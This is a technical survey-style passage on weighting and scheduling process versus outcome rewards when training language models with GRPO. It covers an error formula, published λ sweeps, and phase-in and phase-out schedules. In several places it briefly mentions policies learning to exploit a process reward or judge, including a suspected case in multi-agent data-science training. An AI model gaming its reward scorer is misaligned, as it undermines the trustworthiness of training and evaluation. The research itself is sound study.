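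They also note that no method of combining the two can beat the unbiased estimator for every possible bias. This holds when estimating a single number. For three or more numbers at once, some estimators have a lower total error than the plain average, so the limit is less strict for a gradient with billions of components.

The formula also fails when the policy never succeeds. The accuracy gradient and the outcome estimate are then both zero, so the estimate has no error. With s_o² = 0, the formula gives w = 0, and the policy never changes. A process reward can still help by leading the policy to states where success becomes possible, but the error in the current gradient does not measure this benefit. The formula is therefore a guide only for policies that already succeed occasionally.

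### What the formula implies for a schedule

Dividing the process share by the outcome share gives

w / (1 − w) = s_o² / (s_p² + b²).

The process reward should get more weight as training proceeds if its errors shrink faster than the outcome reward's variance, and less if they shrink more slowly. The errors and the variance must all be measured relative to the squared length of the true gradient. On that scale, the outcome reward's variance is roughly proportional to 1/p when the success rate p is low, so raising p from 1% to 10% cuts the variance to about a tenth.

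Retraining a PRM on the policy's own rollouts could justify phasing in the process reward. If retraining cut the squared bias from 9 to 0.25, the third case would become the second, and the best share would rise from 0.10 to 0.57.

With a frozen PRM or a hand-written rule, the best share for the process reward falls during training instead. Suppose training starts at the first case, with a share of 0.44, and the outcome variance then falls from 4 to 1 while the process errors stay the same. The best share drops to 0.17. If the policy also learns to exploit the process reward and the squared bias grows from 4 to 9, the best share drops to 0.09. A fixed coefficient has to compromise between the best values for the start and end of the run.

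### Three published sweeps

*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) trains models to solve mathematics problems and call software tools. A small model splits each rollout into subgoals and matches each one to a type of skill. GPT-5-mini then scores each subgoal from 0 to 3 against a checklist for that skill. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) instead compares each step with the calculations in a reference solution. Its process reward is the fraction of steps that match, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

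*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial stories in which people own, lend, break and repair objects. A program checks whether the model's whole chain of reasoning matches the correct one, and a rollout with a wrong final answer earns no reward.

All three papers use GRPO and give the process reward a weight λ and the outcome reward 1 − λ.

| Sweep | Policy | Task | Values of λ | Best λ | Training runs per value |
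|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Ferraro | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Mathematics and tool calls | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.3 | Not reported |
| Palandye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 107-million-parameter model trained from scratch | Artificial logic problems | 0 to 1 | 0.8 for deduction | 1 |

In the SCRIBE experiments, a moderate process weight did best on every benchmark. BFCL is a test of tool calling.

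| Benchmark | Before training | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.1 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 91.0 | 82.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 51.7 | 63.3 | 51.7 | 33.4 |
| BFCL | 33.0 | 33.3 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 29.9 |

Training at λ = 0.7 left the policy worse than it began on all three. For tool calling, the weight also seems to have mattered more than the quality of the judging. When the same judge scored individual steps without the checklists, apparently at the paper's default weight of 0.3, the policy reached 44.6 on BFCL. The full method scored lower than that at both 0.1 and 0.5.

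The exact optimum is less certain. Each score is an average over eight runs, but the paper does not mention repeating the training with different random seeds. The BFCL score rises 18 points between λ = 0.1 and 0.3, then loses most of that gain at 0.5. This peak is sharper than the smooth curve in the error formula would suggest, so chance may have contributed. The sweep also has no run at λ = 0, so it cannot show how much the process reward improved on the outcome reward alone.

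Palandye and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. The more weight they gave the process reward, the better the policy did, except at λ = 0.1.

| λ | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% |

Each result comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole trend. Random variation alone would typically produce a 14.4-point gap between the best and worst of five runs only if the standard deviation between runs were about 6 points.

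The best coefficient here also depends on the measure. Accuracy was 2.6 points lower at λ = 0.9, but the reasoning was logically sound far more often. In a sample of 45 problems, Palandye and colleagues found sound reasoning in 60% of solutions at λ = 0.9, 40% with the outcome reward alone and 22% with the process reward alone. The process-only policy wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that this policy produced more valid steps and solutions closer in length to the reference, but their results show the reverse.

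In the logic experiments, the best value of λ differed between types of problem. Zhu and colleagues tried six values on two training sets. Gains on deductive problems, which ask for the state of an object after a series of events, peaked at λ = 0.8. On abductive problems, where the model must work out which event is missing from a story, training at λ = 0 made the policy worse, but λ = 0.2 was enough to prevent this. Results on the other two types varied above 0.2 with no clear pattern.

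### Why the best values disagree

The process rewards differ in accuracy. Comparing numbers with a reference solution can reject a valid alternative method, but it won't accept a wrong calculation because it reads well. Its bias is probably small on short arithmetic problems, and the formula then gives a large process share. A judge or a PRM usually has more bias, which can vary with the problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared a PRM's scores with the correctness of finished solutions. The two agreed reasonably well on MATH-500, less well on OlympiadBench, and worst on the harder DAPO-MATH set, where many correct solutions got low scores. A coefficient tuned on easy problems may therefore be too high for hard ones.

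Palandye and colleagues' process reward also includes much of the outcome reward, because the last calculation in a GSM8K reference solution normally produces the answer. In the pencil problem, a third of the process reward for a three-step solution depends on getting 18. Training with this process reward alone is therefore quite different from training with only a PRM's score for each step.

Policies that fail more often may also need more help from the process reward. The clearest evidence comes from Agrawal, Liu and Huang, who selected 2,969 MATH problems on which every sampled attempt had failed after an epoch of ordinary GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only those problems in three separate runs. One used the outcome reward alone, one used a PRM alone, and one used VeriGate, which applies the outcome reward to groups with both successes and failures and the PRM to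 groups in which every rollout fails.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 20.0% | 49.4% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| PRM only | 36.4% | 64.5% | 18.1% | 15.7% |
| VeriGate | 35.0% | 68.0% | 22.9% | 14.4% |

When almost every rollout fails, even an imperfect PRM can be much better than no signal. Singh and colleagues' mixture did not help on very hard problems, but their process credits could not rank one failed attempt above another, whereas the PRM here could. The benefit is not uniform. When Agrawal, Liu and Huang repeated the comparison with 280 hard GSM8K problems, the gains were mostly under 3 points.

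*SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether sources support a claim, suggests one reason that dense rewards are most useful early in training. Its process reward is a weighted sum of several parts, including correct formatting. After supervised fine-tuning, the policy still made formatting errors 28% of the time, so rollouts in a group tended to get different total rewards even when they agreed on the final label. Once the policy formats nearly everything correctly, the formatting reward stops varying and no longer influences the update, even though its weight hasn't changed.

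The evidence that weaker models gain more is mixed, though. With the SCRIBE reward, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 22.6 points on MATH-500, while the stronger Qwen model gained 6.7 of a possible 10.9. On AIME, the stronger model gained more, 20.0 points compared with 14.1.

The choice of training problems can matter more than the size of the model. Agrawal, Liu and Huang found that before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 46% of MATH problems and 83% of DAPO-MATH problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 42% and 79%. Switching from MATH to DAPO-MATH therefore nearly doubled the share of problems on which only a process reward could rank the attempts.

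The values of λ are even harder to compare because the papers build the mixture differently. In the logic experiments, an extreme case, a wrong answer earns nothing, so the process reward adds no signal when every attempt fails. A correct answer earns 1 if the reasoning matches and 1 − λ if it doesn't, so raising λ reduces the credit for correct answers with flawed reasoning. At λ = 1, the reward is the same as the test criterion, which requires both parts to be right. The better result at 0.8 suggests that a little partial credit helps. In this design, the outcome reward is denser than the process reward, the reverse of the usual cold start.

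GRPO's normalization also makes the difference between λ = 0.8 and λ = 1 larger than it looks. If a group contains some correct answers but no correct reasoning, its rewards are all 0 or 1 − λ, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the factor 1 − λ. The group therefore gives a full-sized update at any λ below 1 and no update at λ = 1.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang also tried adding the outcome reward to every step, with the process reward at full weight and an outcome weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Raising the outcome weight brought no consistent gain and sometimes reduced accuracy on GSM8K and AMC. This may be because adding the outcome reward to every step let the policy get more reward by writing longer solutions. VeriGate credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. If this experiment did the same, the first step of a correct ten-step solution would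 collect the outcome reward ten times, compared with three times in a correct three-step solution.

When Singh and colleagues fixed the outcome weight at 1, their mixtures became clearly harmful somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 2 (process shares of 0.50 and 0.67). The SCRIBE policy fell below its starting level at a process share between 0.5 and 0.7. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the rewards and their scales differ, but neither result supports giving most of the weight to a learned or sampled process reward when the policy already succeeds fairly often.

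### The dip at λ = 0.1

Palandye and colleagues suggest that the mixture at λ = 0.1 did worse than the outcome reward alone because the two rewards gave conflicting signals. The difference could also be due to chance. It is 4.5 points, about 2.3 times the standard error from testing on 1,319 questions, but that standard error does not include variation between training runs.

The cancellation of λ may also have contributed. If the training program added the rewards before normalizing them, the process reward kept its full influence in groups where every attempt failed. In groups with both successes and failures, the outcome reward dominates at λ = 0.1, because a success adds 0.9 to the total while matching half the reference steps adds 0.05. The policy would learn mainly to get the answer right from the mixed groups and only to match reference steps from the failed groups. At λ = 0 the failed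 groups have no effect, and at λ = 0.9 both kinds of group favour matching the reference.

With five rollouts and a 30% success rate, about 17% of groups would contain only failures, and more if the problems differed in difficulty. This may be enough to matter, but the explanation is untested. The process-only run also learned from failed groups and did best of all, which counts against the explanation because it means those updates cannot have been harmful in themselves. Rerunning λ = 0 and λ = 0.1 with several seeds, under both joint and separate normalization, would show whether the dip is real and whether cancellation causes it.

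### Running a small sweep

The best values differ so much that a designer needs to sweep the coefficient on the actual policy, problems and process reward. A small sweep can work as follows.

1. **Fix the form of the mixture first.** Normalize the two rewards separately, or centre the process scores without dividing them, so that λ still has an effect when every rollout fails. Record the typical size of each reward's advantages, because a coefficient means little without them.

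2. **Estimate the errors if the policy sometimes succeeds.** Compute both updates on n batches from the starting policy without training it, and put them on the same scale. The variation between batches gives s_o² and s_p². To estimate b², use separate batches for the two rewards, take the squared distance between the two average updates and subtract (s_o² + s_p²)/n. If successes are too rare for this, go straight to the training runs.

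3. **Train with process shares of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9.** Tripling the share each time is fine enough. If the error formula holds and the best share lies between 0.1 and 0.9, at least one of these values gives three-quarters of the possible improvement or more. The run at 0 shows whether the process reward is worth using at all.

4. **Use at least three seeds for each value, then repeat the best ones.** Give every value the same seeds, problems and compute. If the four values were equally good and the average for each had a standard error of 2 points, the apparent winner would still finish about 2 points above the mean. New seeds for the two best values and for 0 remove this selection effect.

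5. **Measure outcomes on held-out problems, in two groups.** Separate the problems that the starting policy never solved from those it sometimes solved. An average over both can hide a process reward that helps with the first group and harms the second. Runs must last long enough for some initially hopeless problems to become solvable, or the sweep will measure only the start of training.

6. **When two values do equally well, choose the lower one.** Too small a share gives up part of the gain, while too large a share can leave the policy worse than it started. Repeat the sweep after a change of scorer or training problems, and try a lower share after a large increase in batch size.

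## Starting with the outcome reward and phasing in the process reward

A schedule changes λ during the run. One kind starts with the outcome reward alone and raises λ later, once the process reward is more reliable or the policy has begun to succeed.

### Why wait

In an outcome-only phase, every update uses a signal that is usually accurate, and an untested process reward cannot determine the updates from groups in which every rollout fails. Early updates also affect which rollouts the policy samples later, so bad behavior learned early can persist.

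Delaying the process reward also gives a PRM that trains alongside the policy time to gather data, because every rollout in the outcome phase comes with a label. Choudhury's experiments showed that a PRM trained on too few rollouts can do a lot of harm. Under the error formula for a fixed mixture, the best process share also rises over time if the PRM improves fast enough.

The case for delaying the process reward is weaker when it comes from a frozen PRM or a hand-written rule, because neither learns anything during the outcome phase. That phase also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and a PRM that learns from those rollouts may then give the same reasoning high scores.

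### Step, linear and sigmoid schedules

Let t be the training step and λ_max the final weight on the process reward, with the outcome reward's weight fixed at 1. A step schedule switches the process reward on at step T:

λ(t) = 0 if t < T, and λ_max if t ≥ T.

A linear schedule raises the weight steadily between steps T₁ and T₂:

λ(t) = λ_max × (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁),

with λ = 0 before T₁ and λ = λ_max after T₂. A sigmoid schedule follows an S-shaped curve centred on step T_m:

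λ(t) = λ_max / (1 + e^(−k(t − T_m))).

The constant k sets the steepness of the sigmoid, and the weight takes about 4.4/k steps to go from 10% to 90% of its maximum. The table uses λ_max = 0.3, a jump at step 300, a linear rise from step 200 to step 400, and a sigmoid with T_m = 300 and k = 0.03.

| Training step | 100 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
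| Linear | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0007 | 0.014 | 0.055 | 0.15 | 0.245 | 0.286 |

The step schedule is the easiest to interpret, because any sudden change after step 300 probably comes from the process reward. A gradual rise gives the designer time to notice trouble and return to the last weight that worked, but this works only if λ keeps its effect in groups where every attempt fails. That requires normalizing the two rewards separately, or centring the process scores without dividing by the standard deviation.

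### Choosing the trigger

A trigger based on the training step makes runs easy to compare, but at step 200 one policy can have a 30% success rate and another 2%. The alternative is to tie λ to a running average of the success rate. For example, λ could be zero below 10%, rise linearly between 10% and 30%, and stay at its maximum above that. If each update uses 64 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, an average over 20 updates has a standard error of less than one percentage point at a 10% success rate, which is accurate enough for this purpose.

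*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) proposes a trigger of this kind but does not test it. The paper trains teams of language-model agents with a judge that scores every action. It suggests rewarding successful runs first, even mediocre ones, and shifting the emphasis to quality once success rates stabilize. At a cold start, the designer should also require a minimum success rate, because a policy stuck at 1% also has a stable rate.

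Li and colleagues' results suggest tracking each type of problem separately. Between epochs 11 and 21 of training on data-science tasks, success on held-out regression tasks stayed at 87.5%, while success on classification tasks fell from 56.2% to 43.8%. The judge had given higher scores to regression tasks throughout, and Li and colleagues suspect the agents learned to exploit this. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one training run and the fall amounts to two attempts out of sixteen. Still, an overall average could trigger the phase-in while success on one type of problem was falling.

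A trigger based on the PRM's accuracy directly tests whether the PRM is good enough to use. But ordinary accuracy is misleading when success is rare. At a 1% success rate, a PRM that always predicts failure is right 99% of the time. A better measure is how often the PRM scores a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 50%. With 20 successes to test on, the standard error of this measure can be as large as 10 percentage points, and a policy with a 1% success rate needs about 2,000 rollouts to produce those 20. The measure also doesn't show whether the PRM can rank one failure above another.

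Both triggers may never fire if the policy does not improve, so they need a deadline after which the designer changes the training setup.

### A worked schedule

Suppose a run has 1,000 updates of 64 prompts with eight rollouts each. It follows the linear schedule above, so the first 200 updates use only the outcome reward. The table shows what those 200 updates contain if all prompts are equally hard and the success rate stays where it began. (A policy that improves would do better than this.)

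| Starting success rate | Mixed groups per update | Mixed groups in 200 updates | Successful rollouts in 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 990 | 1,020 |
| 0.05 | 21.5 | 4,310 | 5,120 |
| 0.2 | 53.3 | 10,650 | 20,480 |

At a 20% success rate, the plan works as intended. Most groups contribute to an update, and the PRM has over 20,000 successes to train on before λ rises above zero. At 1%, about 94,500 of the outcome phase's 102,400 rollouts belong to groups that contribute nothing, and the phase's 200 updates contain only as many mixed groups as 19 updates would at 20%.

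This gets worse when the problems vary in difficulty. If the policy solves 2% of the problems half the time and never solves the rest, each update contains only about 1.3 mixed groups on average, all from problems that the policy can already solve.

If the policy has barely changed by step 200, the process reward then determines the updates from groups in which every attempt failed, just as it would have at step 0, so the first fifth of the run's updates only delayed the problem.

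An experiment in *ICPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows roughly how little GRPO learns in these conditions. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model only on questions for which its sampled answers had been all correct or all incorrect. Its MATH-500 score rose from 51.0 to 56.2, compared with 76.5 after training on the full set. The small gain probably came from groups that became mixed when the model attempted the questions again.

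### Remedies for an idle outcome phase

The simplest remedy is to add easier prompts. If half the prompts in each batch are problems the policy solves 20% of the time, the number of mixed groups per update rises from 4.9 to about 29. But the PRM then learns mostly from easy problems, so the designer should check its scores on the hard ones before raising λ for them.

Sampling more rollouts per prompt produces more mixed groups only if the total number of rollouts also grows. At a 1% success rate, going from eight to 32 rollouts per prompt raises the share of mixed groups from 8% to 27%. But if the total stays at 512 rollouts per update, the number of prompts falls from 64 to 16, and the number of mixed groups falls from 4.9 to 4.4 on average. If the total does grow, using the extra rollouts on more prompts would do about as well.

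Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raises the success rate, and it can do so without teaching better reasoning. If a policy with a 1% success rate formats its actions wrongly in four out of five rollouts, teaching it the format could raise the rate to about 5%. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a training stage used only to reduce invalid rollouts and teach the model its action format.

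If none of this raises the success rate, starting with the outcome reward is the wrong order. Training then requires a process reward from the first update, despite the risks, and that reward has to be able to rank failures.

### Sparse-to-dense training in games and robotics

*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive experiments on this order. The idea comes from toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals. The agent receives the sparse reward for reaching a goal, and the dense reward adds a potential-based bonus for getting closer to it. The experiments compare sparse-only, dense-only, sparse-to-dense and dense-to-sparse rewards, with three switch times for each of the last two.

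The tasks were varied:

- In LunarLander, the agent lands a spacecraft.
- In CartPole-Reacher, it balances a pole while bringing the tip to a target.
- In UR5-Reacher, it moves a robot arm with six joints to a random position.
- In two Minecraft mazes and a navigation task based on the game Doom, it finds a goal from first-person images.

The first three tasks used soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from it. The mazes used PPO and the Doom task used A3C. Both are on-policy methods, like GRPO, so they learn from fresh rollouts and then discard them. The table shows average scores over at least six trials, in units that differ between tasks.

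| Task | Switch after this share of training | Sparse-to-dense, in the same order | Sparse only | Dense only | Best dense-to-sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 10%, 20%, 40% | 138.7, 63.4, 168.9 | 142.5 | 139.7 | 142.4 |
| CartPole-Reacher | 8%, 17%, 25% | 3.2, 14.6, 5.3 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| UR5-Reacher | 4%, 8%, 12% | 65.5, 65.7, 94.2 | 0 | 64.2 | 0 |
| Cross maze, goal 1 | 10%, 20%, 30% | 69.7, 77.2, 75.4 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 57.3 |
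| Cross maze, goal 2 | 10%, 20%, 30% | 63.6, 62.9, 57.6 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 57.3 |
| Playroom maze | 10%, 20%, 30% | 23.0, 21.9, 25.8 | 17.5 | 18.9 | 17.6 |

For the cross maze's remaining goal, the best sparse-to-dense score was 81.9, compared with 67.3 for dense only. Sparse-to-dense also did best on the Doom task, including in rooms whose wall textures the agent had not seen in training.

Sparse-to-dense scored highest on every task at its best switch time, but this comparison favours it because it had three chances to beat a single dense-only result. On the robot arm, the two earlier switches did no better than dense only, and only the latest reached 94. On LunarLander, two of the three switches did worse than dense only, and scores for the middle switch varied greatly between trials. The playroom maze supports sparse-to-dense most consistently, since all three switch times beat both sparse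 only and dense only by at least three points.

Park and colleagues conclude that the best time to switch is in the first third of training, although their best switch in LunarLander was at 40%. On the robot arm, they tested no switch later than 12%. The latest switch they tested worked best on the robot arm, in LunarLander and in the playroom maze, so the best time for these tasks may be later than any they tested.

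### Why the gain was not about noise

The dense reward measured the distance to the goal and was as accurate in the first episode as in the last. Waiting could not have made it more reliable, so these results do not show that waiting protects a policy from a noisy process reward.

Park and colleagues instead credit exploration. Their agents took more varied routes through the playroom maze with the sparse reward and headed more directly for the goal with the dense reward. A distance reward can discourage useful detours, such as moving an arm away from its target to get around an obstacle. They also argue that the switch leads to flatter minima, where the loss changes little when the parameters change. The robot arm results complicate this argument, because the policies trained on the sparse reward alone had the flattest minima and scored zero.

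The arm is the closest match to a cold start, because the sparse reward alone never produced a useful policy there. Yet training with that reward for 3,000 episodes first helped the agent learn much more from the dense reward. Two features of SAC may explain this. It rewards the policy for acting randomly, so the agent keeps exploring even when it never reaches the goal. It also stores that experience in a replay buffer for later updates, although in this implementation the stored experience retains its original rewards.

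GRPO does neither, so a language model that never succeeds in its outcome phase ends the phase almost exactly as it began.

A replay buffer cannot explain all the gains, because the mazes used PPO, which doesn't have one. But in the mazes, agents trained on the sparse reward alone scored 83% to nearly 100% as high as those trained on the dense reward, so they were learning from real successes. In the two tasks where agents trained on the sparse reward scored about zero, the algorithm was SAC, which does use a replay buffer. For an on-policy method such as GRPO, the table therefore supports starting with the outcome reward only if the policy already succeeds fairly often.

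In an earlier case, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) also phased in an accurate reward. Their paper, *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes training a simulated two-legged robot to walk over obstacles, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. An untrained robot falls far more often than it advances, so it can learn to stand still. To check for this, MacGlashan and colleagues measured how much the robot's choice of action would change without each part of the reward, and found that the penalty dominated early in training.

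They then cut the penalty's weight to 0.01 and raised it smoothly to 1 during training. Over ten trials, the robot moved forward more during early training than it did with a constant weight. The penalty always correctly indicated whether the robot had fallen. The agent eventually learned to walk without the schedule too, so the schedule's benefit was faster early learning.

Algorithms such as SAC use a critic, a network that predicts future reward, and changing the reward weights on a schedule makes its predictions out of date. MacGlashan and colleagues avoided this by training a separate prediction for each part of the reward and applying the weights afterwards. GRPO has no critic, so it doesn't have this problem.

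### Phasing in a confidence bonus

Wang and colleagues tested a phase-in with language models. ICPO gives a bonus that depends on how probable the policy found each response compared with the others in its group. Less probable responses usually get more, so that the policy learns from correct answers it would rarely give. The reward for a response is

R + ω × min(S, R/2),

where R is the outcome reward, S is the confidence score and ω is the weight. R is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for correct formatting. A well-formatted wrong answer can therefore gain at most 0.05ω, while a correct one can gain up to 0.5ω.

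The weight rises along a curve for the first 40% of training, then falls linearly. Wang and colleagues argue that the policy's choices are so random early in training that a response's low probability is little indication of whether it is worth learning. Later, the remaining improbable responses may be mostly noise. Wang and colleagues compared four schedules on a 7-billion-parameter model. Each table cell lists the average score on four general benchmarks, followed by the average on three mathematics benchmarks.

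| | Weight stays at its maximum | Weight later falls |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight from the start | 55.4, 49.5 | 56.1, 50.5 |
| Weight rises first | 56.4, 50.6 | 57.2, 51.9 |

Ordinary GRPO scored 54.7 on the general benchmarks and 49.7 on mathematics. Gradually raising the process reward's weight added 1.0 or 1.1 points on the general benchmarks and 1.1 or 1.4 on mathematics, depending on whether the weight later fell. These gains are small, and in both comparisons 1.1 points of the mathematics gain came from the AIME, where the score rose by the equivalent of one problem out of 30.

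The gradual rise in ω can matter only in groups where the outcome rewards differ. ICPO adds the bonus to the outcome reward before normalizing, so ω cancels when every response in a group has the same outcome reward. The bonus also differs from a PRM's score because it rates whole responses by the policy's own confidence and its cap depends on the outcome reward.

### Four schedules for an uncertainty reward

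Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know*, found larger differences between schedules. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO to search biomedical databases and summarize what it found. The reward was

R_code + 4R_judge + αR_conf.

R_code rewards database queries and programs that run correctly. R_judge is the number of relevant, supported facts that a language-model judge counts, divided by 20 and capped at 1. R_conf is higher when the model is more confident in the words of its summary. Only α, the weight on R_conf, changed during the 100 training steps.

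| Schedule | Weight α on confidence | Average α | Useful claims, company data | Useful claims, cancer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 27% | 29% |
| Fixed | 1/3 | 0.33 | 30% | 25% |
| Deferred | 0 for 50 steps, then 1/3 | 0.17 | 50% | 41% |
| Periodic | 2 on every tenth step, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | 55% | 44% |
| Adaptive | Up to 2, depending on R_judge | Varies | 78% | 43% |

Deferring the confidence reward worked clearly better than the fixed weight on both datasets. Stoisser and colleagues explain that rewarding confidence from the start discourages the model from exploring the database, which leads to shallow summaries. On the company data, the deferred schedule produced about 3.0 useful claims per summary, compared with 1.4 for the fixed weight.

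The deferred schedule also used half as much confidence reward overall. Without a run at a constant weight of 1/6, the comparison cannot separate the effect of delaying the confidence reward from the effect of using less of it. The periodic schedule, whose weight averaged 0.20 and peaked at 2, has the same problem.

The adaptive schedule is not a phase-in over time in the strict sense. It sets the weight separately for each rollout:

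α = 2 × exp(−50(R_judge − 0.5)²).

The weight peaks when the judge counts ten facts and falls to 0.27 at six or fourteen, so finding more facts can lower the reward. If R_conf is 0.8, a rollout with ten facts receives 3.6 from the judge and confidence terms together, while one with fourteen receives about 3.0. The adaptive policies finished with averages of 9.3 and 10.5 claims per summary, close to the peak at ten. The 78% figure was measured after a final step that filters out uncertain summaries. Before filtering it was 71%, and the paper does not say whether the other schedules had the same filter.

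The first phase of the deferred schedule also lacked an accurate outcome reward. The main reward came from a judge's count, and training on it without the confidence term lowered the share of correct claims on the company data from 60% to 27%. Because the experiment added one unreliable reward to another, its result is better evidence for delaying a reward that restricts exploration than for starting with the accurate signal.

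### The missing direct test

A limited search found no experiment that starts with a verified outcome reward alone and then phases in a noisy PRM. Palandye and colleagues kept the weights constant in the mixtures they tested. *ConsensusBench* (2026) uses the opposite order, training on process rewards alone for one epoch and then on outcome rewards alone. The next section describes a comparison of both directions on GSM8K.

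A direct test would need to control for the total amount of process reward. The linear schedule in the worked example has an average weight of 0.21 over 1,000 updates, so the control run would fix λ at 0.21. The test should also compare a frozen PRM with one that keeps learning from new rollouts. If the phase-in beats its control only with the PRM that keeps learning, the likely reason is that the PRM improved during the wait. If it beats its control with both, exploration is a more likely explanation. Repeating the comparison with starting success rates of about 1% and 20% would show whether the policy needs early successes for the wait to help.

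## Phasing out the process reward before the model exploits it

A phase-out schedule gives the process reward its full weight from the first update and later lowers that weight to zero. While nearly every rollout fails, the process reward supplies most of the updates. Once the policy succeeds fairly often, the outcome reward alone produces an update from most groups. Longer training against one scorer also gives the policy more chances to find what the scorer overrates. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that each added shaping reward gives the policy something else to exploit. More frequent success and longer training against the scorer both lower the best process share in the error formula for a fixed mixture.

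A linear phase-out reverses the linear phase-in. It holds λ at its maximum, then lowers it steadily to zero between two chosen steps. Like a gradual phase-in, it needs either separate normalization of the two rewards or centering without dividing by the standard deviation. Otherwise, groups in which every rollout fails keep a full-sized update until λ reaches zero, then lose it all at once.

### When the right answer almost never appears

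*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a dense reward helps when success is rare, using two tasks small enough to measure exactly. In one, a model had to solve a single AIME problem by finding how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. In the other, it had to produce a particular line from a film.

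For the AIME problem, a judge checked the solution for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later milestones earned more so that the policy would not stop at the easy ones. The correct answer, 117, earned 1 regardless of the steps, and 118, the result of counting one pair twice, earned 0.6. The policy lost 0.3 for going in circles without reaching the answer and 0.5 for leaving out the required answer format. For the film line, the dense reward was lower the more single-character edits the model's text needed to be correct.

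The table shows how often each model succeeded before and after training.

| Model and task | Before training | Outcome reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Same model, first fine-tuned towards the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Same model, first fine-tuned away from the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, film line | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
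| Qwen2-1.5B, film line | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, film line | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-8B, film line | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The dense reward made the largest difference on the AIME problem, but a model with a low starting rate does not always need one. Qwen2-7B began at 3.5% on the film line and learned it from the outcome reward alone, after about 40 steps without progress.

Neither reward produced a success when the model started at zero. The AIME model that started at zero learned something from the dense reward, since its average reward rose to about 0.6, but that is the most a wrong answer can earn.

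On the film line, the dense reward worked less well than the outcome reward for a policy that already succeeded fairly often. After fine-tuning had raised Qwen3-1.7B's starting success rate to 14%, training with the outcome reward raised it to 98.7%, while the dense reward produced fewer exact matches. Clay and colleagues suggest that the edit count favours the exact line too weakly over a close one, since a single wrong letter in this 68-character line lowers the dense reward by only about 0.015.

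The AIME reward caused no such loss, possibly because every correct answer earns the same reward of 1. As failures become rare, partial credit stops affecting the updates, so this reward largely phases itself out.

Each model was trained and tested on a single item, and the researchers wrote the AIME milestones for that specific problem, so the process reward was about as accurate as one can be. The experiment supports starting with a dense reward when success is rare, but it doesn't show that a noisy PRM would work as well. *ExpRL* (2026) applies the same order to a broad set of questions. A judge first rewards attempts for their similarity to reference solutions, and then the model trains on a sparse outcome reward.

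### Training a model to edit film trailers

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, compared a fixed process weight with a phase-out. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to edit film trailers with software tools. There were four kinds of task:

- In Content Selection, the model picks the shots that belong in a stretch of the trailer.
- In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order.
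- In Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and ends.
- In Fine Cut, it adds dialogue, music and transitions, then renders the result.

The model trained on 716 tasks from 43 films, and the tests used 81 tasks from six other films. Each run had 50 updates, with 16 tasks per update and eight rollouts per task.

The outcome reward is a score from 0 to 1 for the finished edit. For the first two kinds of task, a formula compares the edit with the released trailer. Gemini 3.1 Pro acts as a judge and supplies the whole score for Fine Cut and part of it for Rough Cut. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, supplies the process reward by giving each turn +1 for new information or real progress, 0 for routine work and −1 for an error. The program averages three of these judgements, normalizes the two rewards separately and adds them, with the outcome reward at weight 1.

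One run used the outcome reward alone, and another kept λ at 0.5 throughout. The third kept λ at 0.5 until update 20 and then lowered it to zero by update 30:

λ(u) = 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³.

Because of the cube, the weight falls mostly early on. It is 0.36 at update 21, 0.17 at update 23 and 0.06 at update 25.

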